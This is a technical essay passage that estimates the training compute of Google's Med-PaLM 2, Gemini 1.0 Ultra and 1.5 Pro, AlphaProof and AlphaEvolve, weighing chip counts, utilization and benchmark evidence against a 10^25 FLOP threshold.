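6 × 340 × 10^9 × 488,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about 0.014% of the estimate for PaLM 2. Ten times as much fine-tuning would still be negligible next to the doubt about the token count.

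Med-PaLM 2's best MedQA score was 86.5%, compared with 67.2% for Med-PaLM. The 86.5% came from a version that Google fine-tuned only on MedQA. The general version, which Google also trained to answer consumers' questions, scored 85.4%.

Part of that 85.4% came from extra inference compute. With five worked examples in the prompt and a single answer per question, the general version scored 79.7%. With the 11-answer vote that Google had used for Flan-PaLM, it scored 83.7%, about 16 points more than Flan-PaLM. A technique called ensemble refinement raised the score to 85.4%. The model writes 11 answers with explanations, then reads all 11 and writes an improved answer, doing this second step 33 times. The most common improved answer becomes the final one, so the model generates 44 answers for each exam question.

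With five examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA, and an earlier version, GPT-4-base, scored 86.1%. Both beat Med-PaLM 2's 79.7% in the same format, although neither had special medical training. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review, reports that GPT-4 has since passed 90%. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the scores are consistent with PaLM 2 having used less compute than GPT-4. Results from one exam aren't enough to tell whether PaLM 2 used 7 × 10^24 or 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, especially since Google had tuned Med-PaLM 2 for that exam.

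Physicians also compared Med-PaLM 2's written answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers by other physicians. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers on eight of nine criteria, including agreement with medical consensus and risk of harm, but the physicians' answers did better at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant content. Length may have influenced the ratings. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer had 794 characters and the median physician's answer had about 338.

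The *Nature Medicine* version adds a harder test of 20 questions that specialists had sent to a hospital consultation service during routine care. Singhal and colleagues let Med-PaLM 2 look up studies and websites through Google Search and revise its answers for this test. Specialists preferred the model's answers to those of general physicians 65% of the time, but specialists and general physicians both preferred a specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time.

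## Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro

After PaLM 2, Google moved its medical research to Gemini, the model family it introduced in December 2023. Google has not published the training compute for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest first-generation model, or for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a more efficient model announced in February 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Ultra and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 1.5 Pro. The Ultra estimate relies partly on unofficial reports of how many chips Google had, and the 1.5 Pro estimate relies on test scores alone.

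### Med-Gemini

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu et al., 2024) describes Med-Gemini, the family of medical models that succeeded Med-PaLM 2. Med-Gemini-L 1.0, meant for difficult clinical reasoning, is a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Med-Gemini-M 1.5, which handles medical images, videos and long patient records, is a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also reportedly the version of Gemini that Google used for AlphaProof's training problems.

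The Ultra version scored 91.1% on MedQA, 4.6 points above Med-PaLM 2's best result. The larger base model is not the only reason for the higher score, because the Ultra version also used web search. It writes several lines of reasoning, and if they leave the answer uncertain, it searches the web and tries again with the results. Scores may not be able to rise much above 91%, because clinicians who rechecked the test judged 7.4% of its questions unfit for use. Some lacked key information, and others had wrong answers or more than one defensible answer.

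Saab and colleagues taught the model to search by having it generate worked solutions to MedQA questions, with and without search results, and then training it on those solutions. They also added 260 long answers written by experts to the training data. They don't report the compute used, but fine-tuning's share of the compute is roughly its share of the tokens. A million examples of 2,000 tokens each would be 2 billion tokens, and Ultra almost certainly trained on trillions. A companion paper, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), adds fine-tuned variants for 2D images such as X-rays, for CT scans and for genetic risk scores.

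### What Google disclosed about Ultra

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the hardware only in general terms. Google trained Ultra on TPU v4 chips, the type it had used for PaLM, in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods, spread across several data centers. The chips within a SuperPod shared the work of running the model, while each SuperPod processed a different portion of the data and synchronized its copy of the model with the others.

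Google left out the number of parameters, tokens, chips and training days. It gave sizes only for the two Nano models, which run on phones and similar devices and have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google declined to give specifics about the training to DCD, a trade publication about data centers. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed only that training took place at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each.

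Google did say that it chose the number of training tokens for its largest models by the method behind Chinchilla. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N².

A dense model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would then have about 645 billion parameters and use 13 trillion training tokens. This formula would give a fair estimate of Ultra's compute if a reliable parameter count leaked, but without one it gives only the ratio of data to size.

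Google also reports that 97% of the elapsed time in its largest training job went into useful new steps, up from 85% before. It kept spare copies of the model's state in memory instead of relying on copies saved to storage, so training could resume quickly after a machine failed. Lost time, which complicated PaLM's hardware estimate, is therefore a minor problem for Ultra, and the hardware method would work well if Google had published the number of chips and the training duration.

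### Estimating Ultra from the hardware

Outsiders use two different chip counts for Ultra. The lower one, 57,000, comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, which suggested that Google could have trained Ultra on two groups of seven SuperPods (57,344 chips in total). Epoch AI's entry for Ultra in *Compute-intensive models* lists 57,000 chips.

The higher count comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that Google had amassed 77,000 TPU v4 chips for the Gemini effort. But the effort included smaller models and experiments, so Ultra's training run may have used fewer. Google also kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each SuperPod as spares, so even if it used fourteen SuperPods, slightly fewer than 57,344 chips were working at any one time.

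With a peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, 40% utilization and 2.592 million seconds in a 30-day month, the lower count gives

57,000 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP per month.

The higher count gives 2.2 × 10^25. The totals for different training times are:

| Training time | 57,000 chips (FLOP) | 77,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
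| 3 months | 4.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 months | 6.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 9.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The choice of chip count changes the result by a factor of only 1.35. The duration matters far more, but there is very little evidence about it. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025), a geophysics review, reproduces a table by Thompson that lists 57,000 chips for 100 days, or 136.8 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip count probably comes from SemiAnalysis. The 100 days may be a guess, since it is a round number and Google never published the duration.

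Ultra's training run is unlikely to have been much shorter than a month. Google wrote in its report that it expected silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result without any error message, to affect training "every week or two". That would be an odd description of a run lasting only two or three weeks. At 40% utilization, 57,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three weeks, and even at 25% they would pass it within a month. Ultra's training therefore very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, provided that the lower chip count is roughly right.

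The 40% utilization is also an assumption. Google reported 46.2% for PaLM, which it trained on two Pods. Ultra's chips exchanged results between data centers, which might have slowed them, although Google says its network was fast enough for this kind of training. For 57,000 chips running for four months, 30% utilization would give 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP and 50% would give 8.1 × 10^25.

### Why the published estimates differ

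Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute from 9 × 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher estimate appeared in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2024. Epoch AI used the lower one later that year in a study of trends in training compute and has kept it since.

The current estimate combines a hardware calculation with benchmark imputation. The hardware calculation alone, which Epoch AI published in a notebook, gives 6 × 10^25. The notebook's text gives a training time of three to six months, but its code uses one to six months. Using three to six months in the code raises the result to 10^26.

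A rough reconstruction shows how much the estimate depends on training time. The notebook cites both chip counts and assumes 40–60% utilization. With 66,000 chips at 49% utilization, near the middle of both ranges, Google would have performed 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP a month. For a range of one to six months, the geometric mean is about 2.4 months, which gives 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For three to six months, it is 4.2 months, which gives 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

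A shorter assumed training duration would therefore explain most of the drop from 9 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with the benchmark scores lowering the estimate a little further. This is an inference from the notebook, not Epoch AI's own account of the change. If it's right, the revision had little to do with new facts about Google's hardware.

In August 2023, before Gemini came out, SemiAnalysis's *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023) predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year, which would be about 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A SemiAnalysis chart from June 2024 puts Ultra lower, at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The same chart puts Llama 3 405B, which Meta had not yet released, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30% above the true figure.

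An analyst writing on a forum settled on 8 × 10^25 as a compromise between two figures. The analyst noted that SemiAnalysis's figure of 7 × 10^25 would take 57,000 chips about four months at 40% utilization, while 77,000 chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 in the same time.

These estimates are all within a factor of two of one another, but they share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Epoch AI and the forum analyst used the same two chip counts, and the analyst took the duration from SemiAnalysis's estimate. An error in any of these inputs would affect every estimate that used it.

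Cost estimates don't provide an independent check either. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that Ultra's final training run cost $30 million in hardware depreciation and energy, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. When the length of a run is unknown, they can calculate the chip-hours from the estimated compute, and they probably did so for Ultra. The cost estimate would then depend on the compute estimate and couldn't confirm it.

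Cottier and colleagues give a more helpful error range. They treat training chip-hours as accurate to within a factor of three, which puts Ultra between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI grades the entry in *Compute-intensive models* "Speculative", which formally allows a factor of 31. The bottom of that range would be 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than PaLM took. Google described Ultra's training as a significant increase in scale over PaLM 2, which took more compute than PaLM, so the lower part of the range can be ruled out.

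Cottier and colleagues also estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For Ultra, that would be 6 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The extra compute would count only toward a limit on a company's total development compute.

The long-term trend in training compute is another possible check. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and found that growth of four to five times a year would lead to 4–8 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023. This matches the estimates for Ultra, but Epoch AI had included Ultra in the data that gave those growth rates. The data from before GPT-3 would, by itself, have supported growth of three to seven times a year. Over three and a half years, that gives 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is too wide a range to check the estimates.

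Epoch AI's 5 × 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable central estimate, and matches about three months of training on 57,000 chips. It is more likely to be too low than too high, because using more of the 77,000 chips or training for a fourth month would raise it. A total above 10^26 would require more than six months on 57,000 chips or about four and a half on 77,000. Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its data to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

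### Gemini 1.5 Pro

There isn't even a rumored chip count for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the model in February 2024. In *Our next-generation model*, they call it a mid-size model that performs about as well as Ultra "while using less compute". They don't specify whether they mean compute for training or for running the model, but they describe the new design as more efficient for both.

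Gemini 1.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so a parameter count would be of little use for estimating its compute unless it gave the number of active parameters. The attention term that the 6ND rule leaves out could also matter more than usual, because the model can process texts of up to a million tokens. For a million-token text, in a dense network as wide as PaLM, that term would be about 4.5 times the rest of the forward pass. At that ratio, if 5% of the training tokens came from such texts, training compute would be almost a quarter higher than the rule's estimate. Google has not said how much of the training used texts of that length.

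Epoch AI's figure of 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP avoids these problems because it comes entirely from benchmark scores. The method's average error, a factor of 2.2, gives a range of 7.2 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25. The upper end of its 90% interval, a factor of 5, widens the range to 3.2 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^25. The top of the wider range is above the central estimate for Ultra, but if Google meant training compute by "less compute", the realistic upper limit is Ultra's own total, perhaps 5 × 10^25.

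The estimate could be too high or too low. If it is as large an overestimate as the one for DeepSeek-V2, also a mixture of experts, the true figure is 3.4 × 10^24, not much more than PaLM's. But Epoch AI assumed that 1.5 Pro was at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out later. If it was less efficient, Google needed more compute than estimated to reach the same scores.

Test scores alone are weak evidence of a model's training compute. Google says that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Ultra perform at a broadly similar level. Applying the curves that Epoch AI used for 1.5 Pro to Ultra's scores would also give a similar compute estimate, roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would take 57,000 chips only a month to do that much computation, and the hardware evidence suggests that Ultra's total was about three times as high. Google's efficiency improvements between the two models would explain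 why the curves give too low an estimate for Ultra. Without hardware evidence for 1.5 Pro, its range of about 3 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP is hard to narrow, and 10^25 is well inside it.

### Other models called Gemini

Gemini 1.0 Pro, the middle size of the first generation, probably took far less compute than 1.0 Ultra or 1.5 Pro. The estimate in circulation is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one twenty-eighth of the estimate for Ultra and less than PaLM's total. It has weaker support than the other figures, but it is compatible with Google's statement that pretraining took "a matter of weeks" and a fraction of Ultra's resources. At 40% utilization, a single SuperPod of TPU v4 chips would perform 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 46 days. Several SuperPods running for the same time would also fit Google's description, so the true figure could be several times higher.

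Gemini 1.5 Pro's estimated training compute is nearly nine times that of 1.0 Pro, though the two have the same size label. Pichai and Hassabis report that 1.5 Pro did better than 1.0 Pro on 87% of the benchmarks Google used.

The Nano models are even smaller, and Google trained them by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Google did not publish their token counts, but if the larger Nano had processed 10 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule would give about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding any compute used by the model it learned from.

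Saab and colleagues used all four of these base models for Med-Gemini:

| Medical model | Base model | Main use | Base model's estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Complex reasoning with web search | 5 × 10^25 |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Images, video and long records | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Summaries and referral letters | 1.8 × 10^24 |
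| Med-Gemini-S 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Nano | New data types, such as heart recordings | perhaps 10^23 |

A cap of 10^25 FLOP on training compute would almost certainly have ruled out the version of Med-Gemini with the record MedQA score. It would probably have allowed the version that summarizes medical notes and writes referral letters. Saab and colleagues report that Med-Gemini did better than human experts on those tasks.

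## AlphaProof and the Gemini model that wrote its training problems

AlphaProof's prover, the network that finds the proofs, has only 3 billion parameters. Training it probably took somewhat less than 10^24 FLOP, and using Gemini to write its practice problems may have taken about as much again. The total exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if it includes Gemini's own training.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The technical account, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*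 in November 2025.

### How the prover works

A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic works on a goal, a statement still to be proved, and either proves it or replaces it with new goals. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lean rejects an invalid tactic immediately, so the prover gets reliable feedback at every step.

The prover has an encoder, which reads the current goal, and a decoder, which suggests six tactics at a time. The network also estimates how much of the proof is left. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe an open-source prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. The search repeats three steps:

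1. Follow the most promising branch of the search to an unexplored goal.
2. Get tactics for that goal from the network, run them in Lean and discard the ones that fail.
3. Pass the network's new estimate back up the branch, so that the next round can take it into account.

One round is called a simulation. The method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, but proofs branch in a way that games don't. A proof by induction, for example, splits a goal into a base case and an inductive step. The prover has to prove both, but when it chooses between two tactics for the same goal, only one has to work. The search tree tracks both kinds of branching, and the prover can work on the base case and the inductive step separately.

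Whenever AlphaProof's search finds a proof that Lean accepts, the proof becomes training data for the network, which can then solve harder problems.

### Eighty million practice problems

This kind of learning needs far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean statements. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the model turned about 1 million problems, ranging from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, into about 80 million statements. Nature Asia's press release for the *Nature* paper (2025) also gives the figure of 80 million.

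The translations did not all have to be accurate. A mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so the prover can practise by trying to prove or disprove it. In the settings listed in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, half of the attempts are to disprove the statement.

The training software also favored problems at the edge of the prover's ability. A statement that the prover had proved many times in a row got a thousandth of the normal weight, and one it had repeatedly failed to settle got a tenth. The search budget started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% with every failure, up to 16,000.

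Gemini also had a smaller part in the Olympiad result itself. Four of the six contest problems required finding an answer, such as all functions with a certain property, and then proving it correct. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a reader quotes in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct answer was among them each time. All three problems that AlphaProof solved were of this type. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

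### Pretraining the prover

Before it practised on any problems, the prover trained on a dataset of 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass through this text takes

6 × 3 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

The prover went through the text many times, however. Hubert and colleagues list 3 million training steps with 4,096 examples each. An example has up to 1,024 tokens for the encoder and 256 for the decoder, so the total is

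3 × 10^6 × 4,096 × 1,280 = 1.57 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 52 passes. The 6ND rule then gives 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

That figure is roughly twice too high, because the rule assumes that every token passes through the whole network. In AlphaProof, the encoder processes its own tokens and the decoder processes the others. The size of each part follows approximately from the published design. The encoder has 18 layers and the decoder has 24. If the network is 2,048 values wide, as its 16 attention heads of 128 values suggest, the encoder has about 1.2 billion parameters and the decoder about 2.0 billion. The sum, 3.2 billion, is close to the stated 3 billion. The encoder processed about 12.6 trillion tokens and the decoder about 3.15 trillion, which gives

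6 × (1.2 × 10^9 × 12.6 × 10^12 + 2.0 × 10^9 × 3.15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is about three times the compute Google used to train the smallest PaLM, which has nearly three times as many parameters. Training compute depends on how long a model trains as well as on its size.

The next stage was fine-tuning on human proofs from Lean's mathematics library. The training data was 300,000 pairs, each consisting of a goal and the tactic a person had applied to it. The stage ran for 500 steps of 4,096 examples and used at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which hardly affects the total.

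Kripner and Straka attribute only 10 TPU-days to AlphaProof's base training. That is too low to cover the pretraining, because even a single pass through 300 billion tokens would take longer on any TPU available at the time. The number may refer to the fine-tuning on human proofs.

### Main reinforcement learning

For the main reinforcement learning run, the available figure is chip time. Kripner and Straka give it as 80,000 TPU-days, or 6.9 × 10^9 seconds on one chip. They don't name the type of chip, and neither do Hubert and colleagues in their supplement. The result therefore depends on two unknowns, the chip's peak speed and the utilization:

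| Chip | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Total at 10% utilization | Total at 40% | Total at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 1.97 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| TPU v4 | 2.75 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| TPU v5p | 4.59 × 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| TPU v6e | 9.18 × 10^14 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The v6e is unlikely because Google announced it only in May 2024, and Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof during the weeks before the Olympiad in July. The TPU v4, which Google used for PaLM and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, is a reasonable middle case.

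Chip utilization was probably lower than in ordinary language-model training. Most of the work is search, in which the network writes tactics one token at a time and then waits for Lean to check them. Chips do this much less efficiently than they process large batches of existing text.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a Google DeepMind collection of research problems in Lean, allows a rough check. In it, an updated AlphaProof, still with 3 billion parameters, uses about 0.05 TPU-hours per 1,000 search simulations on v6e chips. That is 0.18 seconds of chip time per simulation. Reading a goal of 1,024 tokens and writing six tactics of 64 tokens each takes the network about 4 × 10^12 FLOP. The chip therefore does about 2.2 × 10^13 useful FLOP/s, which is 2.4% of a v6e's peak speed and would be 8% of a v4's.

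If 2024 chips ran the search equally fast, 80,000 TPU-days would be about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An older chip would probably have been slower, and most goals are shorter than 1,024 tokens, so the true figure could well be lower. This suggests the main run was closer to 2 × 10^23 FLOP than to 8 × 10^23. But the chip-time figure comes from a later version of the system and may include time when the chip was idle.

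The learning steps account for a small part of this compute. The run had 1 million of them, again with 4,096 examples each, which comes to at most 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On TPU v4 chips at 10–40% utilization, that is 4–17% of the total, and search accounts for most of the rest. AlphaGo Zero's training was similar, though search took an even larger share of its compute.

### Adding Gemini's share

Writing AlphaProof's training problems took more chip time than its reinforcement learning. Kripner and Straka put the problem writing at 100,000 TPU-days, which would be 2.4 × 10^23 to 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP on TPU v4 chips at 10–40% utilization. That averages 108 seconds of chip time for each of the 80 million statements. This seems long for a few lines of Lean, so the total may include rejected translations or the fine-tuning of the Gemini model.

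The components add up as follows, assuming TPU v4 chips at 10–40% utilization wherever only the chip time is available:

| Component | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning on human proofs | 2 × 10^19 |
| Main reinforcement learning | 1.9–7.6 × 10^23 |
| **Prover alone** | **3.2–8.9 × 10^23** |
| Gemini's writing of the problems | 2.4–9.5 × 10^23 |
| **Prover and problems** | **5.6 × 10^23 to 1.8 × 10^24** |
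| Training of Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| **Everything** | **1.6–1.8 × 10^25** |

Gemini's own training makes up at least 90% of the last total. Whether AlphaProof exceeds 10^25 therefore depends on whether a law would count that training, and on how accurate the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is. That estimate is based only on test scores.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also may not have written the problems. Google DeepMind's announcement mentions only "a Gemini model", and the passage quoted in the forum thread names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model used for the contest answers. The full total would be only about 2.4 to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if the much smaller Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the problems, and above 5 × 10^25 FLOP if Gemini 1.0 Ultra did.

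Kripner and Straka estimate a much higher figure, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding Gemini's own training. Their number implies about 9.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the speed of a TPU v6e at full utilization. They also include 500 TPU-days of extra training for each of the 244 problems in the test they use to compare provers. Those 122,000 TPU-days are reasonable to include when comparing all the compute behind a test result, but they were not needed to produce AlphaProof. Without them, the remaining chip time comes to between 4.3 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on TPU v4 chips at 10–40% utilization.

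NanoProof offers a little evidence on whether a smaller model could have written the problems. Kripner and Straka trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of text and some 258,000 steps from human proofs. It then practised on 96,967 machine-translated statements from a public dataset, about 1/800 as many as AlphaProof had. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute. It solved 50.8% of the problems in MiniF2F-Test, a set drawn from olympiads and undergraduate courses. AlphaProof solves nearly all of MiniF2F, and Kripner and Straka acknowledge that NanoProof is not good enough for Olympiad problems.

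So a prover of this kind can work with far fewer practice problems, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of AlphaProof's advantage came from Gemini, because NanoProof also had much less pretraining and practice time. Since even inaccurate translations are usable, a weaker translator might have hurt AlphaProof's performance less than one would expect. Testing this would require training the same prover on a smaller model's translations.

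### Test-time reinforcement learning

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further, using test-time reinforcement learning. An AI system generates up to millions of variants of the problem, and the prover trains on these together with the original. The method is the same as in the main run, but these problems replace the 80 million general statements. A proof of an easier variant may contain a step that the original also needs, and because the network learns from each proof, it becomes more likely to suggest that step again.

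Hubert and colleagues changed some of the settings for this purpose. The search budget starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, so it would reach 16,000 after seven failures. Human proofs and data from the main run together make up a quarter of the training data, whereas human proofs made up a tenth of the data in the main run.

The next table shows how much additional compute raised the share of past Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved in two subjects. The compute is converted at TPU v4 speed and 10–40% utilization. In the first two rows, AlphaProof uses search alone, and in the other two it also uses test-time reinforcement learning.

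| Chip time per problem | FLOP per problem | Algebra | Number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 3.3 × 10^15 to 1.3 × 10^16 | 44.8% | 38.6% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 1.2–4.8 × 10^18 | 53.1% | 61.3% |
| 50 TPU-days | 1.2–4.8 × 10^20 | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| 500 TPU-days | 1.2–4.8 × 10^21 | 72.6% | 75.7% |

In combinatorics the score rose only from 11.2% to 20.3%, although the last row represents 360,000 times as much chip time as the first. Both problems AlphaProof failed to solve at the 2024 Olympiad were in combinatorics. During the contest, the system used the same kind of training and took up to three days for a problem, while human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. It would need about 170 chips to use 500 TPU-days within three days.

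The supplement also lists 2.5 million learning steps for this mode. With the main run's batch size and full-length examples, those steps would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, several times what a TPU v4 could do in 500 days at peak speed. Either the examples are much shorter or most runs stop much earlier, so chip time is the safer basis for an estimate.

This counts as training, even though it happens when someone uses the system, because it changes the prover's parameters. One problem takes 500 TPU-days, or 0.6% of the chip time of the main run. Each new problem needs its own training, so 160 problems would take as much chip time as the main run.

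### AlphaProof Nexus

In May 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the Lean proofs itself (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). Gemini drafts a proof with gaps, edits it, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The older AlphaProof prover is now an optional tool that Gemini can call to fill a gap.

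Their example is a problem that Paul Erdős and others published in 1996. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers, even where they are thinnest. Gemini guessed that the answer was no and broke the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them. Gemini then split the fourth into simpler statements, and after several more edits AlphaProof proved the rest.

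Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version of the system on 353 open problems from a catalog of Erdős's questions. It solved nine, at a running cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

They then tested how much each part of the system had contributed by running simpler versions on the nine solved problems:

| System | Result on the nine problems |
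|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Lean only | solved all nine |
| AlphaProof alone | solved none |
| Smaller Gemini models with Lean only | solved none |

The version without AlphaProof was about as good as the version that could call it on most of the problems where Tsoukalas and colleagues compared costs, but two of the hardest were much cheaper with the full system. The full system also included an evolutionary search inspired by AlphaEvolve, so the savings can't all be attributed to AlphaProof. Tsoukalas and colleagues had built the full system because simpler ones did poorly on competition problems when they planned the study. They attribute the simpler version's improvement partly to better language models.

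The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaProof. It ran in a search mode that needs less compute, without test-time reinforcement learning, because Tsoukalas and colleagues preferred to use the compute for Gemini. As a tool within Nexus, it used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, far less than the 50 to 500 TPU-days of test-time training. A system led by Gemini 3.1 Pro had also already solved the nine problems, and the results might have differed on a set that AlphaProof had solved first. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved all nine, while AlphaProof alone solved none.

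This makes the large general model much harder to do without in Nexus than in the original AlphaProof. The original needed Gemini to produce a set of practice problems, and anyone with that set could in principle have trained the 3-billion-parameter prover with less than 10^24 FLOP. In Nexus, Gemini finds the proofs, and the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not replace the larger model. Google has not published the training compute of any of these models, so the result can't be converted into a minimum number of FLOP. The models may also differ in ways other than compute.

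Like Nexus, the strongest current mathematical systems are typically agents built on large general models such as Gemini Pro and GPT Pro, according to Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works. The small prover is still useful when a quick check that takes little compute is enough. For example, Google DeepMind runs it on new submissions to its Formal Conjectures collection, because an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof often means that someone mistranslated the problem into Lean.

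## AlphaEvolve and Gemini 2.0

When Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google has not published the training compute of either model. A cap on training compute applies to each model separately, so Pro matters most. Training Pro probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, and perhaps about 10^26, but the evidence is even weaker than for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

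### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a program that already runs, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of the program. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Take a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
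2. Show them to a Gemini model with their scores and ask for an improvement. The model usually returns only the lines to replace.
3. Make the changes and run the evaluation function on the new program.
4. Save the new program and its score in the database.

Google's tutorial *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* gives the simple example of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program arranges the circles in rings around a central one. Gemini can rewrite this arrangement in any way, but it can't change the evaluation function, which lies outside the marked part. If circles overlap or extend outside the square, the function returns a score of minus infinity and an explanation, which Gemini receives in later rounds.

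*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. A search that always continued from the best program so far could stop finding improvements, so the database also preserves variety. Novikov and colleagues based the database on two older methods. One keeps the best program of each of several kinds, and the other lets separate groups evolve largely on their own.

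AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The previous record of 49 came from Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve broke it by improving a program that searches for such methods. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The approach only works where a computer can score candidate solutions, which excludes problems that need laboratory experiments.

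AlphaEvolve discovered a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. An early version of AlphaEvolve found this rule, so Gemini 2.0 Pro may not have contributed to it. AlphaEvolve also made a piece of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. The software performs the same multiplications in less time, so the change raises utilization but doesn't reduce the number of operations or put a model further below a compute cap.

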